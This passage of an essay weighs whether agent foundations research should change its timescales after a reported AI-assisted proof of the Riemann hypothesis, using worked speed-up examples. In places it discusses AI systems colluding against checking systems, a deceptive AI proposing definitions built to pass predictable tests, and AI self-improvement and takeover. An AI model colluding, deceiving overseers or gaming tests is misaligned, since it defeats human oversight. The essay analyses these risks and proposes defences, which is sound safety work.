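The rest of the paper needed new definitions. DupocBot reads its opponent's entire source code, which real AI systems can rarely do. Duclaux and colleagues therefore defined a game in which each program receives only a probability for each opponent it might be facing. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The team uses cooperation to represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another, so more cooperation is a worrying result here. Somebody had to decide that partial knowledge was worth studying and find a way to define it, because the answer to the 2022 question did not supply this game.

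## Should plans for agent foundations still rely on the old timescales?

MIRI turned away from theory in 2024 because it thought alignment research was too slow to meet the deadline, the date by which a theory of agency is needed to help make advanced AI safe. AI-assisted mathematics may have changed both the pace of the research and the time left. Some people conclude that the old timescales no longer apply and that researchers should resume the theory. Others think the old pace still holds for the part of the work that matters. A third group agrees that AI has made the old timescales obsolete but thinks it has also brought the deadline closer.

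### Resuming work that looked too slow

The best argument for discarding the old timescales starts from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If AI can supply those, it may soon supply the definitions that agent foundations lacks.

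Alpöge's announcement, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), partly supports this. An older proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, and Alpöge credits Claude with the startling suggestion of how long the chain should be. Alpöge chose the setting, but a student who made that suggestion would get credit for an original idea.

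*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* considers whether more computing might be enough to produce new concepts. A language model trained on a precise problem that nobody can solve without a new concept ought to find that concept eventually, if it runs for as long as necessary. Ruthenis objects that the amount of computing matters, because a program that wrote proofs at random would also succeed eventually. He wrote this before the famous proofs of 2026, which suggest that the amount needed is feasible for some problems.

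However, the AI systems behind those proofs were working towards an exact statement, so they could check whether an idea helped. A theory of agency has no exact statement to work towards, so physics may be a closer comparison. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This was only one attempt, and physicists also need experiments to choose between theories.

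One sceptic has suggested a better test, which is whether mathematicians begin taking concepts from language models' reasoning and building on them. The sceptic would be surprised and alarmed if they did, because inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting is a much narrower target than proving something new. The Riemann proof may soon provide this test. According to Defector, people have already shortened its 17 million lines of Lean to 300,000, or 76,000 with extreme compression, and some Fields medallists are starting to understand it.

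Those who want to resume the theory can also draw on an older argument. In 2023 one defender of mathematical safety research called it premature to conclude that timelines were too short for the work to matter:

- Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. If it comes soon, every approach is less likely to succeed, and if it comes later, foundational research has time to help.
- Policy and ordinary engineering might keep roughly human-level systems in check for a decade or two. They would probably not be enough for far more capable systems, so people could use the extra time to develop a theory.
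- Engineering research on safety was no longer short of money, and people with a talent for mathematics are not always suited to it. Theory therefore took little away from more urgent work.

Faster proofs strengthen the second point, because researchers could get more done in the same decade. But when asked whether language models could speed up this kind of theory, the defender replied that they would probably help people build more capable AI just as much, which would make them a net loss. Another reader worried that some ideas in agent foundations, such as those about planning and search, were also useful for building more capable systems.

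### A pace that proofs do not change

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked at MIRI for seven years, holds the most pessimistic version of the view that the old pace still applies. He estimates that even three times the alignment research of the past two decades would fall far short, and this estimate does not depend on the history of mathematics. He thinks the field lacks people who can work for years on unresolved questions, and making proofs easier to produce does not supply such people.

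He therefore favours making people more intelligent, which he calls "insanely underresearched" in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. The podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) describes the Berkeley Genomics Project, which he co-founded to advance germline engineering. Germline engineering changes genes that children inherit and can pass on.

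Germline engineering depends even more than agent foundations on AGI being far off. If the first enhanced children were born in 2030, they would turn 25 in 2055, and no AI system can shorten that time. So Benson-Tilsen also wants to stop AGI development, and he wants it to carry the same stigma as experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen discusses an objection several people had raised with him, that a more intelligent population would include more people able to build dangerous AI. Events in 2026 give the objection some force. The mathematician who started *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that leading researchers are joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes on the risk of extinction, so high intelligence evidently does not ensure that people will work on safety.

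Augmented humans would also still have to do the research. Yudkowsky shares the view that people should stop trying to produce alignment theory directly and instead create augmented humans to do it. According to one reader's summary of their exchange, Vanessa Kosoy asked him how the augmented humans would produce the theory. If they would need a theory of agency, definitions and theorems that people write now could save them time.

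Benson-Tilsen's estimate is hard to test because it rests on his own judgement of what the research has achieved. It is also an estimate of what more research of the same kind would achieve, whereas AI provers would let researchers discard a bad definition much sooner. He could fairly answer that researchers who approach the problem in the wrong way would discard more definitions without finding a good one.

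### When the deadline moves too

In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, draws a different lesson from the proof. He thinks mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and he expects that AI systems may be good enough within months to begin improving themselves, each version helping to build a better one. If he is right, the AI that speeds up theory also brings dangerous systems sooner.

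All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a theory of agency needs another 50 years of work at the old pace and the deadline is 20 years away. The required speed-up is

years of work left / years until the deadline = 50 / 20 = 2.5.

If AI moves the deadline to five years from now, the required speed-up becomes 50 / 5 = 10. AI has cut the available time to a quarter, so it leaves the field better off only if it makes the research more than four times faster. With a threefold speed-up, researchers would do 15 years' worth of work before the deadline, instead of the 20 they would have done without AI.

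| Effect of AI on the research | Years the theory takes | Years until the deadline | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | No |
| All work 2.5 times faster | 20 | 20 | Just |
| All work 2.5 times faster | 20 | 5 | No |
| All work 10 times faster | 5 | 5 | Just |
| Proofs 100 times faster, and proofs are 10 of the 50 years | 40.1 | 5 | No |
| Proofs 100 times faster, and proofs are 46 of the 50 years | 4.5 | 5 | Yes |

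The last two rows differ only in how much of the work is proofs. Faster proofs alone speed up the research just 1.25 times if formulation takes 40 years, but they are enough for a tenfold speedup if it takes four. The history of logical induction suggests that the field is closer to the 40-year case.

Mathematicians also report speedups well below tenfold. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes him about 50 per cent more productive, although it can often do in minutes what would have taken him hours. He still has to think of theorems, organize the results and understand them. With a 50 per cent gain, researchers would do 7.5 years' work in five years. But he is mostly fitting AI into his old way of working, and he thinks mathematics could go much faster even with a person involved throughout.

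The table also assumes a constant speed-up, although AI systems keep improving. Suppose that research goes 1.5 times faster in the first year and that this factor doubles every year. In five years, researchers would do

1.5 + 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 46.5

years' worth of work, just short of the 50 they need. More than half of it would come in the final year. If AI developers then paused for two months, the researchers could do another four years' worth and finish. If the factor grew by only 20 per cent a year, they would do about 11 years' worth in five years, and a two-month pause would hardly matter.

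The figure of 50 years may also be much too low. Five years of research at ten times the old pace would equal 50 years at the old pace, or two and a half times the work of the past two decades. Benson-Tilsen thinks that three times the work of those decades would not be nearly enough for alignment as a whole.

AI may speed up proofs more than it speeds up AI research. Lean can often check a proof in minutes, but AI researchers may have to train a large model to learn whether an idea works, which takes weeks and a great deal of expensive computing. In May 2026 one supporter of theoretical safety work predicted that AI would be better than nearly everyone at precisely stated mathematics by early 2027, and cited a median forecast of December 2028 for AI systems that outperform human AI researchers. If both dates are right, theorists would have nearly two years to use excellent AI provers before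 AI outperformed human AI researchers, which is a short time for a field that still has to work out what many of its questions mean.

Researchers in agent foundations cannot push the deadline back by refusing to use AI. If the deadline is already five years away, a threefold speed-up lets them do 15 years' worth of work in that time. The unfavourable comparison with a world without AI is therefore a reason to slow AI development, not a reason for theorists to keep proving everything by hand.

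### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

People had linked the Riemann hypothesis with dangerous AI long before the proof. Understanding AI describes a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing equipment for the task. In 2024, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it.

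Yudkowsky raised the same prospect in December 2024. He asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis. He wrote that they might as well feel that way immediately, since the news would predictably come one day. After the proof, he called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the result to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the company might be able to keep enriching it.

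Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. This would be bad for agent foundations in particular, because developers can test whether a new AI model scores higher than the last one, but nobody has an agreed test for a definition of agency. AI could then speed up AI development, which brings the deadline nearer, much more than the agent foundations work that has to be finished before it.

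Because people named this sign in advance, nobody can accuse them of choosing it to fit the outcome. But that does not tell us how reliable it is. Its reliability depends on how much likelier the proof was if dangerous AI is near than if it is not. As an invented example, suppose that we began with a 20 per cent chance that AI would take over AI research within two years. Suppose also that a proof in 2026 had a 30 per cent chance if that was true and a 5 per cent chance if it was false. After the proof, the chance of a takeover of AI research is

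(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60 per cent.

If AI could well be brilliant at mathematics without being good at much else, the 5 per cent should be higher. Raising it to 20 per cent lowers the answer to about 27 per cent. *Understanding AI* takes seriously the possibility of models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

Another way to play down the warning is to say that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than people thought, but this offers little comfort. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's original agenda. Soares grants the point but says it may then be time to worry that radically more efficient AI algorithms are also easier to find than people expect. However, one surprise in number theory is only weak evidence about AI algorithms.

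The proof surprised most forecasters. Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2035. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that bettors then raised the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent within about a week, which Zvi considers an overreaction. A plan for agent foundations that followed such forecasts week to week would have changed direction several times in 2026.

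### Snider's optimistic reading

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that dangerous AI may arrive soon but disputes that the proof makes disaster more likely. He argues that, by luck, AI has become superhuman at research before becoming able to act independently across the wider world. Claude also stayed on its task for weeks and, as far as anyone has reported, did not try to steal someone else's proof. Snider concludes that such a system may let people automate safety research before they face one too dangerous to trust. For example, it might work through the billions of features inside a language model as persistently as Claude worked through 175,000 Lean files.

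Snider expects that if Claude had tried to hack into a university to look for one, security procedures dating from an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face would have stopped it. That would be a success for security, but it would not show that Claude could be trusted.

The Riemann hypothesis is also an unusually easy test of honesty. Claude had little to gain by cheating, because Lean rejects false proofs and the formal statement was public before the work began. In safety research, there are many more opportunities to produce work that looks right but is wrong.

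A commenter on Snider's post adds that the news is good only if there is a solution for an automated researcher to find. If alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. If lasting alignment is much harder than P versus NP, or impossible, the proof shows that AI has become more dangerous but not that it can make itself safe. The commenter says that favoring the second case is only an intuition. Whether people could safely rely on a definition proposed by an AI system is a narrower question for agent foundations, and it does not depend on that intuition.

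### Can people trust a definition from an AI system?

People can accept a machine-checked proof from an AI system they do not trust. They only have to make sure, as James Maynard says in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, that Lean has verified what they wanted to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could compare the formal statement with a definition from 1859.

A proposed definition of agency can't be checked against an earlier one. Lean can check that it is well formed and that certain theorems follow from it, but no proof checker can verify that a definition captures what people meant by "agent" or "trust". A deceptive system of the kind Soares and Fallenstein warned about could do the most damage through definitions. Honest mistakes matter too, and *Anti-Slop Interventions?* warns that as people rely more on AI for research, an error by either the people or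 the AI could push the work drastically off course. It also quotes the view that the main use of early advanced AI should be to solve the alignment problems of much stronger systems. A flawed definition could go unnoticed in that work until people relied on it for a system they could no longer correct.

The natural reply is that people can test a definition by its consequences, as they already do in mathematics. Suppose an AI system proposes that an idealized agent can trust its successor if the successor does at least as well as the agent would in every situation the agent has considered. A researcher uses a prover to search for a terrible successor that meets this definition, and it finds one that behaves perfectly in those situations and disastrously in all others. The researcher then extends the definition to every possible situation. The prover shows that the new version excludes a successor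 that takes an excellent bet the original agent would have declined, because the successor does worse than the agent if the bet loses. Both results help the researcher see what is wrong with each version without having to trust the system that proposed the definition.

One defender of this approach compares it with the way mathematicians come to agree that an unproved assumption in cryptography is safe. The mathematicians combine proofs, failed attacks and intuition, and their judgement is fallible but better than chance. Making precise questions easier to answer should help such a community learn faster, even when no single question captures the whole problem. Moral philosophers and game theorists could test their theories in the same way.

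This only works for consequences that people think to examine and can judge. If a definition gives the wrong answer in 1 per cent of cases, it has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests (0.99^100). A deceptive system that could predict the tests might choose a definition that passed all of them. Researchers could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and asking a different AI model to look for counterexamples. They could also compare definitions that people and AI systems produced separately. Agreement between independent definitions helped to convince mathematicians that Turing had captured what a method is, but agreement between copies of one AI model would be much weaker evidence because they share their training.

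Counterlogicals would remain difficult because people disagree about which answers are right. An AI system might persuade them to accept a definition, but they would have no good way to tell whether the definition was right or just cleverly argued.

### Where to put money and people

If the old timescales no longer apply, the best use of money is to pay people to write precise problem statements. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year and writes ten good problems a year. Each problem then costs $15,000 to write, which would pay for 50 attempts to solve it at the $300 Epoch AI allowed per conjecture. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* similarly suggests that, across mathematics, the ability to judge which questions matter may become scarcer than the ability to produce proofs.

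Some funders already work this way. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, asks how training affects how AI systems behave in new situations. It describes several ways a model could do well in training and then act unsafely, such as when an adversary supplies the worst possible input. Researchers still have to define "unsafely" before a prover can help. One participant in a debate about AI provers thinks that almost no precise problem yet exists whose solution would help much with AGI, but that a single important one could be enough.

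Funders who worry about AI-made definitions would also pay people to look for counterexamples to them. They could offer prizes for finding a system that meets a definition of trustworthiness but plainly should not be trusted, and pay to have several AI models run the same search. This work suits mathematicians who have no theory of agency of their own, because a counterexample can be useful without one.

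Anyone who shares Benson-Tilsen's view would spend much less on theorem proving and more on human enhancement. They would also have to support a long halt to AGI development. It would be more than two decades before enhanced children could contribute, so without a halt even a successful genetics programme would probably come too late.

People who expect AI to move the deadline have the strongest reason to slow AI down. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects that supporters of delay never explain how it would lead to better decisions, apart from Yudkowsky's plan to wait for human enhancement. Another answer would be that delay gives researchers time to develop a theory, provided they are working on one, but the strength of that answer depends on their pace. In the invented example, a year's delay allows 24 years of research at the old pace if AI has made theorists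 24 times faster, but only a year and a half if it has made them 1.5 times faster. Delay and theory are therefore more valuable together than either is alone.

One way to slow AI down is to persuade mathematicians not to join the companies building it. The mathematician who started *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thinks this would be much easier than directing them into alignment research. By this mathematician's count, personal conversations have convinced about 20 people that the chance of catastrophe is above 5 per cent. Another participant replies that people respond better to being told what to do than what to avoid. But suggesting alignment research is difficult when Resolution's learning theory team already has more applicants than it can consider, so paying for people who can hire and supervise mathematicians may do more good than recruiting more applicants.
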